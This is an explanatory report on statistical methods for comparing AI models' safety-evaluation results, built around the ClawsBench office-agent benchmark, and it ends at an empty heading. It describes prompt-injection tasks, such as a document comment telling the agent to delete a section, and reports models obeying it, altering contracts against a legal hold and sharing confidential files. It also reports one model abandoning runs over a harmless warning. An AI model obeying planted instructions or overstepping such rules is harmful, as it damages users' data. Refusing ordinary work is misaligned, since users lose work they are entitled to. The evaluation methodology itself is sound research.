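# Making deployment decisions when safety evaluations cannot distinguish the candidate models

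## When safety tests do not separate the models

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something harmful under set conditions. Developers use the results to choose which version of a model to release, and companies use them to choose a supplier of AI assistants. Regulators may use them to judge whether a firm can fairly advertise its model as safer than its rivals. Often the results do not rank the candidate models, because the measured rates differ by less than the measurement error.

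Somebody still has to choose a model, and it is easy to confuse a reasonable choice with one that has been shown to be safer than the alternatives. Choosing a model for its price or a slightly better score can be sensible even when nobody has shown that it is safer, but it is misleading for the buyer or seller to describe that choice as a finding about safety.

### Six models and 24 safety tasks

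*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) tested six models as office assistants. The models worked as agents, using software tools to act in imitation versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Of the 44 tasks, 24 were safety tasks, which looked like ordinary office jobs but contained a trap. In one, a comment inside a document tells the agent to delete the section on data retention, which the user never asked for. In another, the agent has to update client contracts, but a legal review document forbids any amendment until the clients have received notice. After each run, a program checks how the mailboxes, files and channels have changed and gives a score between −1 and 1. Irreversible harm, such as forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails, makes the score negative. An agent that does nothing scores zero.

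A task, then, is one test scenario, and a trial is one run of one model on one task. Each model had five trials on each safety task, 120 in all. Its unsafe-action rate is the share of those trials with a score below zero. All six models ran with the same added instructions on the same harness, an open framework called OpenClaw. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions, and a different one can give the same model a different rate.)

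| Model | Developer | Unsafe-action rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 7% | 0% to 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 10% | 3% to 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 13% | 3% to 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 23% | 8% to 40% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 23% | 10% to 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 23% | 11% to 35% |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest. In counts, GPT-5.4 took an unsafe action in roughly 8 of its 120 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in roughly 28. Most readers would take that for a clear ranking. But when Li and colleagues compared the models two at a time, no difference remained statistically significant once they had corrected for the number of comparisons. (Fifteen pairs on three measures make 45 tests, and among 45 tests a few will tend to look significant by luck.)

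The models in this table date from early 2026 and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the table illustrates the method but should not guide a purchase today. Other kinds of tests have the same problem. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with thousands of questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction. According to Chandrahas, the dominant practice is to report one number per model and declare the higher one better.

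### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

A score on a safety test contains error because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can handle the same task safely in one trial and unsafely in the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists differences in hardware, randomness in the test environment and variation in the grading procedure, and notes that evaluation software often ignores all this variation. The choice of tasks adds further error, since 24 scenarios are a small selection from all the situations an office assistant might meet. A decision-maker wants to know the true rate, which is the share of trials that would be unsafe if the test ran forever. The measured rate is an estimate of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to treat a language-model evaluation as an experiment, with tools that other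 experimental sciences have long used.

The basic tool is the standard error, which estimates how much a measured rate would vary if someone repeated the whole test with fresh trials. For a rate p from n independent trials it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

A model that takes an unsafe action in 15 of 150 independent trials has a rate of 10%, with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 150), or about 2.4 percentage points. Trials are independent if the outcome of one gives no hint about the outcome of another. Five runs of the same task are not independent, because a model that falls into a trap once will probably fall into it again. The ClawsBench intervals are therefore much wider than this formula would give.

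A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, as *On variation and uncertainty* explains; the exact multiple is 1.96. For the model above, it runs from 5.2% to 14.8%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the 95% describes the procedure, meaning that over many valid repetitions, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. Any one interval either contains it or does not. Even trained people routinely get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a single interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false.

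If the assumptions behind the calculation hold, readers can in practice treat the interval as the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. On this reading, the trials of Claude Opus 4.6 fit a true rate of one unsafe action in twelve about as well as a rate of two in five.

The p-value of a gap between two models' measured rates is the probability of a gap at least that large if their true rates were equal and every other assumption of the calculation were correct. For example, if two models both have a true rate of 15% and each runs 120 independent trials, chance alone will put their measured rates five or more percentage points apart about three times in ten, so the p-value of a five-point gap is roughly 0.3. This is not the probability that the models are equal, since the calculation assumes they are. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when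 p is at or below 0.05.

### Overlapping intervals

Overlapping intervals do not mean that the models have tied, although many people read tables like the one above that way. For example, suppose model A takes an unsafe action in 15 of 150 independent trials and model B in 30 of 150.

| | Measured rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 2.4 points | 5.2% to 14.8% |
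| Model B | 20% | 3.3 points | 13.6% to 26.4% |
| Difference, B minus A | 10 points | 4.1 points | 2.0 to 18.0 points |

The two intervals overlap between 13.6% and 14.8%. But the interval for the difference is entirely above zero and the p-value is about 0.014, so this test does separate the models by the usual standard.

Checking whether the intervals for A and B overlap demands too large a gap between the models. The intervals extend 4.8 and 6.4 points to either side, so they stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of these margins, 11.2 points. The standard error of a difference between independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and the margins combine the same way, so the correct threshold is √(4.8² + 6.4²), or 8.0 points. It is lower than the sum because, for the true rates to coincide inside the overlap, the test would have to make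 A look better than it is and B look worse, each by nearly its full margin, and two such errors in opposite directions are much rarer than either alone.

The way to compare two models is therefore to compute the interval for the difference and check whether it contains zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes this check for pairs of language models and warns that the simple formulas used here become unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In this example, a more careful method gives a similar interval for the difference, from 1.9 to 18.1 points.

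According to Greenland and colleagues, readers can judge significance by looking at two 95% intervals in two situations. If the intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. If one interval contains the other model's measured rate, the difference is not significant. Any other case needs a calculation. In ClawsBench all fifteen pairs of intervals overlap, and for most pairs one interval also contains the other model's rate. But GPT-5.4's rate of 7% lies outside the intervals of the three models at 23%, and 23% lies outside GPT-5.4's interval, so those three comparisons need a calculation.

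In those cases, overlap between two models' intervals does not settle whether the models differ. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the models' results as independent, illustrates this. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is 16 points, with an interval from about 2 to 30. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is also 16 points, but Opus has the wider interval, so the range for the difference runs from about −2 to 34. The models' intervals overlap in both pairs, but only the second range for the difference includes zero. Correcting for the other comparisons would widen both ranges. The calculation is only a guide, because all six models faced the same 24 tasks, so their results are not independent. Li and colleagues tested the differences directly, task by task, and based their null result on those tests rather than on whether the intervals overlap.

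The overlap error is common. Lytsy and colleagues list it, as the "confidence interval overlap fallacy", among the errors that surveys have documented. One of those surveys covered 473 published authors in psychology, neuroscience and medicine.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Even when the calculation is right, a non-significant difference does not show that the models are equally safe. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles treated it as showing no effect. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. There is no comparable count for AI evaluations, but nothing about the field suggests that this mistake is less common there.

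*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* notes that a non-significant result may reflect no effect, a real effect that the study was too weak to detect, or something ambiguous. For safety tests, it is useful to distinguish three cases.

**The models may be nearly equal.** Two different models are very unlikely to be exactly equal, but a buyer only needs assurance that any difference is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test cannot give that assurance, because p-values can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). A narrow interval for the difference can, if it stays within limits the buyer can accept. ClawsBench does not provide such an interval for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, where the rough range for the difference extends to 34 points.

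**The models may differ even if the test was too small to detect it.** A study with an 80% chance of detecting a given difference will miss it one time in five, and *Replication of null results* makes the general point that the weaker the study, the more ambiguous its null result. If the confidence interval for the difference is wide enough to include both zero and a gap that would change the decision, the test has not answered the question. Showing readers the interval seems to help them recognize this. In Australian research that Lytsy and colleagues describe, 39% of students who saw only the outcome of the significance test read a non-significant result as "no effect", compared with 13% of those who saw confidence intervals.

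**The models may differ in ways that the unsafe-action rate does not measure.** Running more trials of the same tasks would not reveal these differences. In ClawsBench, GPT-5.4's low rate comes partly from refusing to work. On OpenClaw it abandoned 39 runs across 21 tasks after reading a harmless warning that authentication was disabled, and an agent that has stopped working cannot leak anything. The three models with a rate of 23% also failed in different ways. When a comment asked for the data-retention section to be removed, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obeyed in 6 of 9 trials and GLM-5 in 3 of 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. On the contracts task, Opus broke the rule in 5 of 10 trials, altering all five contracts each time, while Flash-Lite broke it in 5 of 12 and never altered all five. The unsafe-action rate counts each of these trials as one unsafe action, regardless of the extent of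 the damage. The numbers are too small to rank the models, and they pool trials run under several sets of instructions, but a company whose assistant reads documents from strangers has good reason to check what kinds of failure make up a 23% rate.

The tasks do not measure some differences between the models. For example, the benchmark does not cover Microsoft 365 or GitHub. Li and colleagues also caution that violation rates could differ in everyday work because they wrote the safety tasks to provoke violations.

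The possibility that matters most depends on who is deciding. If the test was too small, a developer comparing two versions of its own model can usually run more trials. A company choosing a supplier often has only published figures, and it will learn more by checking which tasks a candidate failed, and whether its own staff do anything similar, than by comparing rates to the third digit. A regulator judging an advertisement faces the narrower question of whether the test supports the claim. Li and colleagues call GPT-5.4 the safest model in their sample, and it had the lowest measured rate. A company could reasonably have chosen it in April 2026, but could not have cited this test as proof that the other five were less safe.

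## Stating what the comparison must show before testing

A developer replacing the model behind an office assistant usually needs assurance that the new model is not much less safe than the old one, and rarely needs proof that it is safer. A company that advertises the safest assistant on the market needs stronger evidence, while a company buying its first assistant may only want unsafe actions to stay below some limit. These needs call for different tests, and the same data can pass one and fail another, so the decision-maker has to choose what the comparison must show before running any trials.

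### Four questions and their hypotheses

A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, which the tester assumes unless the data provide clear evidence against it, and an alternative hypothesis, which the tester hopes to establish. In the table below, p is a true unsafe-action rate, c is a ceiling and m is a margin.

| Test | Question | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
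| Ceiling | Is the candidate's rate below a fixed limit? | p ≥ c | p < c |
| Superiority | Is model A safer than model B? | p(A) ≥ p(B) | p(A) < p(B) |
| Non-inferiority | Is the new model worse than the current one by less than the margin? | p(new) − p(current) ≥ m | p(new) − p(current) < m |
| Equivalence | Do A and B differ by less than the margin in either direction? | The gap is m or more | The gap is less than m |

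In every row, the null hypothesis is the answer that whoever wants to deploy or advertise the model hopes to reject, so the burden of proof is on them.

A candidate passes the ceiling test if its whole confidence interval lies below the ceiling, regardless of how the other models score. If a company had set a ceiling of 20% before seeing the ClawsBench results, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have passed, with intervals ending at 15% and 19%, and the other four models would have failed. The company could reasonably have shortlisted those two, even though Li and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the six models.

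The upper confidence bound on the harm rate should be below the ceiling, not just the measured rate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing the arguments that justify a deployment, recommends confidence bounds for harm rates, but its worked example accepts a system only because the estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. If that score came from 9 unsafe actions in 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 31%, which is above the threshold, and the system would fail.

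A lower ceiling on the rate of unsafe actions requires more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 trials with no unsafe actions to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model whose true rate is 1%. By the same arithmetic, a ceiling of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials. Taking 100,000 trials as a practical limit, Kaur concludes that developers need another kind of evidence for harms rarer than about one in 70,000.

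### The non-inferiority test step by step

Suppose the current model and the new model each take an unsafe action in 10 of 200 independent trials, a rate of 5%. The developer wants to rule out an increase of 2 percentage points or more.

1. Fix the margin before testing, here 2 points.
2. Run both models under the same conditions and subtract the current model's rate from the new model's. The difference is 0.
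3. Compute the standard error of the difference, here 2.2 points.
4. Compute the 95% interval for the difference, here −4.3 to +4.3 points.
5. Compare the upper end of the interval with the margin. The new model passes only if the upper end is below 2 points.

The upper end of the interval is 4.3 points, above the 2-point limit, so the new model fails. The data are consistent with a true rate of around 9%, nearly double the current model's. An ordinary significance test on the same data gives a p-value of 1, which a careless writer would report as "no significant difference". To have an 80% chance of excluding a 2-point worsening when both true rates are 5%, the developer would need about 1,860 independent trials per model.

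Releasing a new model unless a test detects statistically significant harm can let a harmful update through. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a quality score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A developer following this rule would release the update about 56% of the time. Requiring non-inferiority, meaning evidence that any drop is within the tolerance, would reduce that to less than 0.1%. Noise makes the first rule easier to pass, because a wide confidence interval nearly always includes some acceptable values.

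Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that was harmful in one of 32 categories of use. The lax rule let it through in 99.7% of simulated trials, and the non-inferiority test did so in 2.6%. The harm barely exceeded the tolerance (a fall of 0.022 where 0.020 was allowed), so it was about as hard to catch as a harm can be. The lax rule would catch a much worse update more often, but it doesn't limit how often harmful updates get through. The non-inferiority test was designed to limit that chance to 5%.

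With a 2-point margin, the interval for the difference can support several conclusions:

| 95% interval, new minus current | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −3.0 to −0.5 points | The new model is safer |
| −1.5 to 1.5 points | Non-inferior, and equivalent within 2 points |
| 0.3 to 1.7 points | Non-inferior, but worse than the current model |
| −1.0 to 4.0 points | Inconclusive |
| 2.5 to 6.0 points | Worse by more than the margin |

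A "non-inferior" model can still be less safe than the one it is compared with. If the interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, the new model is measurably worse, but by an amount the developer decided in advance to accept.

### Two one-sided tests for equivalence

Few deployment decisions require showing that two models are equivalent, since nobody rejects a new model for being safer than the old one. Equivalence matters when someone claims that two versions are interchangeable, for example when a supplier substitutes a compressed model that is cheaper to run and relies on the original's safety results.

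The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). Suppose the new model takes an unsafe action in 110 of 2,000 independent trials (5.5%) and the current model in 100 of 2,000 (5.0%). The measured difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.71 points, and the margin is 2 points in either direction.

1. Test the hypothesis that the new model is worse by 2 points or more. The measured difference is 1.5 points below that limit, or 2.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.017. On its own, this step is the non-inferiority test.
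2. Test the hypothesis that the new model is better by 2 points or more. The measured difference is 2.5 points away from that limit, or 3.5 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.0002.
3. Declare equivalence only if both p-values are below the chosen level.

At a level of 2.5% for each test, the models are equivalent within 2 points. The 95% interval for the difference supports the same conclusion, since its range of −0.9 to 1.9 lies entirely between −2 and 2. Many researchers instead use 5% for each test, which corresponds to a 90% interval and makes equivalence easier to show.

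Two models with equivalent rates can still behave differently. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.6 percentage points, yet on nearly 18% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Singh estimates that certifying equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, but the formula behind that estimate gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing. The chance that both pass is nearer 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 3,800 problems.

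### How AI researchers use these tests

AI safety researchers have rarely used either test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is an exception. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without each of three harnesses, and registered a margin of 2 points in advance. Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the harnesses each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant but also equivalent to zero within the margin, so the harm was real but small. The third harness, which splits each question into parts, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

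The study compares harnesses, not candidate models, and individual models can differ widely from its averages. With the question-splitting harness, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a test of resistance to flattering the user, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Equivalence on average is therefore weak evidence about any single model. According to Gringras, evaluations of this kind almost never distinguish "no evidence of harm" from "evidence of no harm".

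Other work recommends the tests or tries them on a small scale. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes standards for measuring how much AI helps people to do harm, recommends equivalence tests instead of claims of "no significant difference". *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines non-inferiority for outcomes such as violation rates, and counts a method as an improvement if it is non-inferior and uses fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small digit-recognition problem, where it kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to certify a new one.

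Researchers who study performance use these ideas somewhat more, though often loosely. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a component that handles some of an agent's steps so that the agent calls an expensive model less often. The measured loss was within the 2-point limit for all three model families. For Kimi, however, the confidence interval extended to a loss of 5 points, so the test did not establish non-inferiority for that family. None of these works uses a non-inferiority test to compare the unsafe-action rates of candidate models, and the most developed rules for such tests come from medicine.

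### What drug regulators require of a margin

Drug researchers use non-inferiority trials when an effective treatment already exists and it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. The trial compares the new drug with the existing one and sets a margin for how much of the existing drug's benefit the new drug may lose. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, defines M1 as the existing drug's whole benefit over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials, and M2 as the largest clinically acceptable loss of that benefit. M2 can never exceed M1.

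The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks. Earlier trials had found that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1 points. Regulators decided that a new drug could lose no more than half of the 2.1 points. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase, and it did.

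The FDA guidance covers effectiveness and makes no recommendations about safety. The European Medicines Agency covers safety in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), on which consultation closed in May 2026. The draft describes trials of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. These trials are the closest precedent for a margin on unsafe actions.

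EMA derives such a margin from the acceptable increase in risk, and it does not accept a margin chosen so that a trial of affordable size can meet it. If no feasible trial can exclude a relevant difference, the company should acknowledge that. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that companies may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. EMA also does not let a company widen the margin on the assumption that the drug will have other advantages. FDA is somewhat more lenient and allows a wider M2 if the company has shown an important advantage. Under either standard, a developer could not widen its safety margin merely because it expects the new model to do better work.

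Both regulators also warn that a poor test can produce a false finding of non-inferiority. Careless measurement tends to make two treatments look alike, which helps a company trying to show non-inferiority but hurts one trying to show superiority. A trial's ability to detect a real difference is called assay sensitivity.

ClawsBench contains a clear example of a test without it. Li and colleagues also ran the six models on OpenClaw without the added instructions, and the unsafe-action rates fell to between 0% and 4%. The rates fell because the models mostly could not operate the office software, not because they had become safer. They completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. Under those conditions, a dangerous model could easily have passed as non-inferior. *Through the looking glass* explains that, for drug trials, EMA suggests adding a placebo group where that is ethical. An AI developer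 can do something similar with little extra work by including a model with a known weakness, such as the current model without its safety instructions. If the test cannot distinguish that model from the others, a finding of non-inferiority is uninformative.

### Setting the margin for an AI model

A decision-maker can set the margin by dividing the number of additional unsafe actions they would tolerate by the number of times the model will face the kind of situation the test covers. That tolerance depends on how severe and reversible the harm is. The invented figures below describe a company whose assistant faces 2,000 such situations a month.

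| Unsafe action | Reversible? | Tolerable additional cases per month | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating unwanted email filters | Yes, within minutes | 40 | 2 points |
| Deleting shared documents | Usually, from a backup | 10 | 0.5 points |
| Sending confidential files outside the company | No | 1 | 0.05 points |

A 2-point margin would allow 40 additional cases a month at 2,000 situations and 400 at 20,000. A supplier with many customers therefore has reason to set a narrower margin than any one of them would. The current rate also matters, since a 2-point increase is modest for a model at 20% but triples the rate of a model at 1%.

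Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Even if both models leaked files only once in 1,000 trials, ruling out an increase of 0.05 percentage points would take about 63,000 trials per model. Most companies will be unable to show non-inferiority for leaks and will have to prevent them another way, for instance by denying the assistant permission to send files outside the company.

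A single unsafe-action rate should not combine all three kinds of action. Suppose that in 200 trials each, the current model takes 8 minor and 2 grave actions, and the new model takes 4 minor and 6 grave ones. Both have a rate of 5%, although grave actions have tripled. The ClawsBench rate has this weakness. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, running on Google's own harness, shared confidential contracts in all ten runs, and each run counted the same as one with a barely negative score.

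One remedy is to weight the actions by severity, counting a grave one as, say, 100 minor ones, and compare the average harm. But people will disagree about the weights, and a large enough fall in minor actions can still offset a rise in grave ones. It is safer to give each severity class its own margin and require the new model to pass every test. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule needs no correction for the number of tests, because a model that is unacceptable in one class still has to pass the test for that class. However, adding tests makes a good model more likely to fail at least one. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 51% chance of passing them all.

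### The costs of the two errors

A non-inferiority test can pass a model that is unacceptably less safe than the current one, or fail a model that is safe enough. With a 95% interval, a model that is less safe by exactly the margin passes 2.5% of the time. With 80% power, a model exactly as safe as the current one fails 20% of the time. Using these conventional settings therefore means treating wrongly passing a model as the worse error, and whether that is right depends on the consequences of each error.

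Accepting a worse model leads to more incidents, some of them irreversible. Rejecting a model that is safe enough means giving up its better work or lower price. If the new model is safer than the current one, rejecting it also allows harm that it would have prevented, so keeping the current model is not automatically the cautious choice.

If the decision-maker can estimate what both errors would cost in dollars, they can calculate when to accept the new model. Suppose accepting a worse model would cost $500,000 and rejecting a good one would cost $50,000. The expected costs are equal when the probability that the new model is worse is 50 / (50 + 500), or about 9%. Below that probability, accepting the model is cheaper. The p-value is not this probability, so the decision-maker has to combine the test result with what else is known about the model. Kaur uses decision theory in a similar way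 to set how strong the evidence must be.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and therefore recommends at least 95% power. This suits a test designed to detect harm, because low power makes such a test more likely to miss dangers. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new model is worse, so the significance level limits the chance of accepting a worse model. A cautious decision-maker would lower that level from 2.5% to perhaps 1%. Higher power would mainly reduce the chance of rejecting a good model.

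### Drift across releases

A margin against the current model limits only how much worse a single release can be. If each release may be up to 2 points worse than its predecessor, ten releases could raise a 5% failure rate to 25% without any of them breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Everson-Stewart and Emerson, in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, describe how a series of slightly worse therapies could lead to an ineffective or harmful one being declared effective. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the one before.

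The rule permits a total increase of at most 20 points, but the expected increase is smaller because a release that is actually 2 points worse will usually fail. Smaller increases are more likely to pass. With 1,860 trials per model, a release that raises the rate from 5% to 5.5% has slightly more than an even chance of passing, and ten accepted increases of that size would double the original rate.

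Testing errors can speed up the drift. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients cross over to the other treatment, the chance of falsely finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Similar mix-ups can happen in AI tests. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because a different version of Gemini had produced them.

The remedy is to compare every release with the same reference model. With a 2-point margin, the tenth release can then be at most 2 points worse than the reference, unless a test wrongly passes a model. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends tying margins for migraine drugs at least partly to the original placebo trials, not only to the latest competitor.

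The developer must keep the reference model working and run it again alongside each candidate, because its old results came from an older harness and perhaps from different tasks. Only a release that proves safer in a superiority test should replace the reference, since replacing it with one that is merely non-inferior would restart the drift. Customers whose supplier withdraws old models cannot repeat the comparison, so a fixed ceiling is the better safeguard for them.

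### What to write down before testing

A short dated document, completed before the first trial, prevents most later disputes. For the office assistant it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the new model non-inferior to the reference model? |
| Models | Exact versions of both, plus a deliberately weakened model to check that the test can detect differences |
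| Conditions | Tasks, harness, instructions, permissions and grading method |
| Margins | 2 points for minor actions and 0.5 points for serious ones, with reasons; permissions block grave actions |
| Error rates | 2.5% for accepting a model that is worse by the margin, 20% for failing an equally safe one |
| Data and analysis | Number of tasks and trials, and the method for computing the interval |
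| Decision | Release if the model passes every test; otherwise keep the current model |

Fixing the question in advance stops a developer from changing it after a disappointing result. The European Medicines Agency considers it rarely acceptable to turn a failed superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial, partly because the company could then choose its margin after seeing the data. A developer that hopes to show superiority but would settle for non-inferiority can plan both tests from the start.

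The document must also cover an inconclusive result, which is likely when the test is small. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, a failed test ends the attempt and the current model stays in service. If the developer repairs the candidate and tries again, it needs new data or a plan for repeated testing that it fixed in advance, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the model passes will eventually pass a bad one. A company choosing its first assistant has no current model to keep using, so it should decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result means not deploying or deploying with fewer permissions.

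An inconclusive result is not evidence against the new model. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow set policies, fixed a margin of 0.10 on its performance score but had only 15 tasks. Four of the six variants failed the non-inferiority test solely because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper attributes to the small sample and not to any harm. A developer with such a result has good reason to run a larger test, and meanwhile keeps the current model because the plan requires it.

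## How many tasks, and how many trials of each

A team that wants a larger safety test can write more tasks or run the existing tasks more often. Repeating a task usually takes much less work, since each new task needs a scenario, realistic files and a program to check the result. But the fifth run of one task adds less information than the first run of another, and eventually further runs add almost nothing.

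### Variation between tasks and between trials

Suppose two models each take an unsafe action in 20% of trials. Model A has a 20% chance of doing so on every task, while model B always does so on one task in five and never on the others. For model A, five trials of one task are as informative as one trial of each of five tasks. For model B, repeating a task always gives the same result, so only new tasks add information.

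Most models fall between these extremes. If p is the overall unsafe-action rate, the outcome of a single trial has variance V = p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

- B, the variance between tasks, measures how widely the tasks' own rates spread around p.
- W, the variance within tasks, is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the model's rate on a given task.

The two parts add up to V. The intraclass correlation, r, is B / V, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that r reflects both the tasks and the agent's consistency. A value measured for one model on one set of tasks may therefore not apply to a different model or set of tasks.

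With m tasks and k trials of each, the variance of the measured rate is

B/m + W/(mk).

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding trials per task shrinks only the second. Miller therefore advises repeating each task until W/k is much smaller than B, because further trials beyond that point make little difference.

### The effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. To derive it, write B as rV and W as (1 − r)V. The variance of the measured rate becomes

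V × (1 + (k − 1)r) / (mk).

With n independent trials the variance would be V/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In a pilot for ClawsBench, Li and colleagues measured an intraclass correlation of 0.48. With 24 safety tasks and five trials of each, the effective sample size is 120 / (1 + 4 × 0.48), or about 41. The other rows of the table use the same formula.

| Trials per task | Total trials | Effective trials |
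|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 48 | 32 |
| 5 | 120 | 41 |
| 10 | 240 | 45 |
| 30 | 720 | 48 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 50 |

Six times as many trials would have raised the effective sample size from 41 to 48. However many trials are run, it cannot exceed m/r, here 24 / 0.48 = 50, and only adding new tasks can raise that limit.

### What ClawsBench could detect

When the six ClawsBench models ran on OpenClaw with the added instructions, the lowest and highest rates were 7% and 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% level, a tester needs

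(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.16²,

or about 74 effective trials per model. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Li and colleagues corrected for 45 tests, and the strictest threshold in that correction is 0.05/45, which replaces 1.96 with 3.26 and raises the requirement to about 159.

Each task with five trials is worth 1.7 effective trials, so the test, which had 24 tasks, would have needed roughly 43 without the correction and 93 at the strictest threshold. With 41 effective trials per model, the chance of detecting the difference was about 55% without the correction and 12% at the strictest threshold. Unlimited trials of the same 24 tasks would have raised the 55% only to 63%. Doubling the trials to 240 per model would have raised it to 59% if the team had run each task ten times,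 and to 84% if it had written 24 more tasks.

The minimum detectable difference is the same limit in percentage points. If one model's true rate was 7%, the other's had to be about 30% or higher, a gap of 23 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a difference. At the strictest threshold, the gap had to be about 36 points. No two of the six models were that far apart, so it is unsurprising that the test found no significant differences.

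These figures treat the two models' results as independent, although all the models faced the same tasks. They also take the correlation from a pilot on a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which completed the fewest ordinary tasks of the six. The pilot used a different harness and left out some of the added instructions, and Li and colleagues do not specify which score the 0.48 describes. Their reliability figures for the unsafe-action rate, discussed below, imply about 0.35. The required number of tasks depends heavily on this value:

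| Intraclass correlation | Effective trials, 24 tasks × 5 | Limit with 24 tasks | Tasks needed, uncorrected | Tasks needed, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 67 | 120 | 27 | 57 |
| 0.35 | 50 | 69 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.48 | 41 | 50 | 43 | 93 |
| 0.80 | 29 | 30 | 62 | 134 |

The correlation also seems to differ between models. Working backward from the published confidence intervals gives about 54 effective trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 27 for Claude Opus 4.6, or correlations of roughly 0.3 and 0.9. These are crude estimates from rounded intervals, but they suggest that Opus failed on much the same tasks every time. If so, extra trials of those tasks would have added almost no information about its overall rate.

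All of this assumes that the decision-maker cares about office work in general and treats the 24 tasks as a sample of it. For a claim about these 24 tasks alone, the variance between tasks does not add to the standard error. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the formula for a fixed benchmark, in which the task term shrinks as the test covers more of the benchmark and disappears when it covers all of it. By that formula, the 16-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is about five times its standard error of about 3 points, so GPT-5.4 very probably has a lower unsafe-action rate on these tasks. This leaves open whether its rate would also be lower on other tasks, such as those in a buyer's own office.

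### Why the pilot's reliability does not settle the matter

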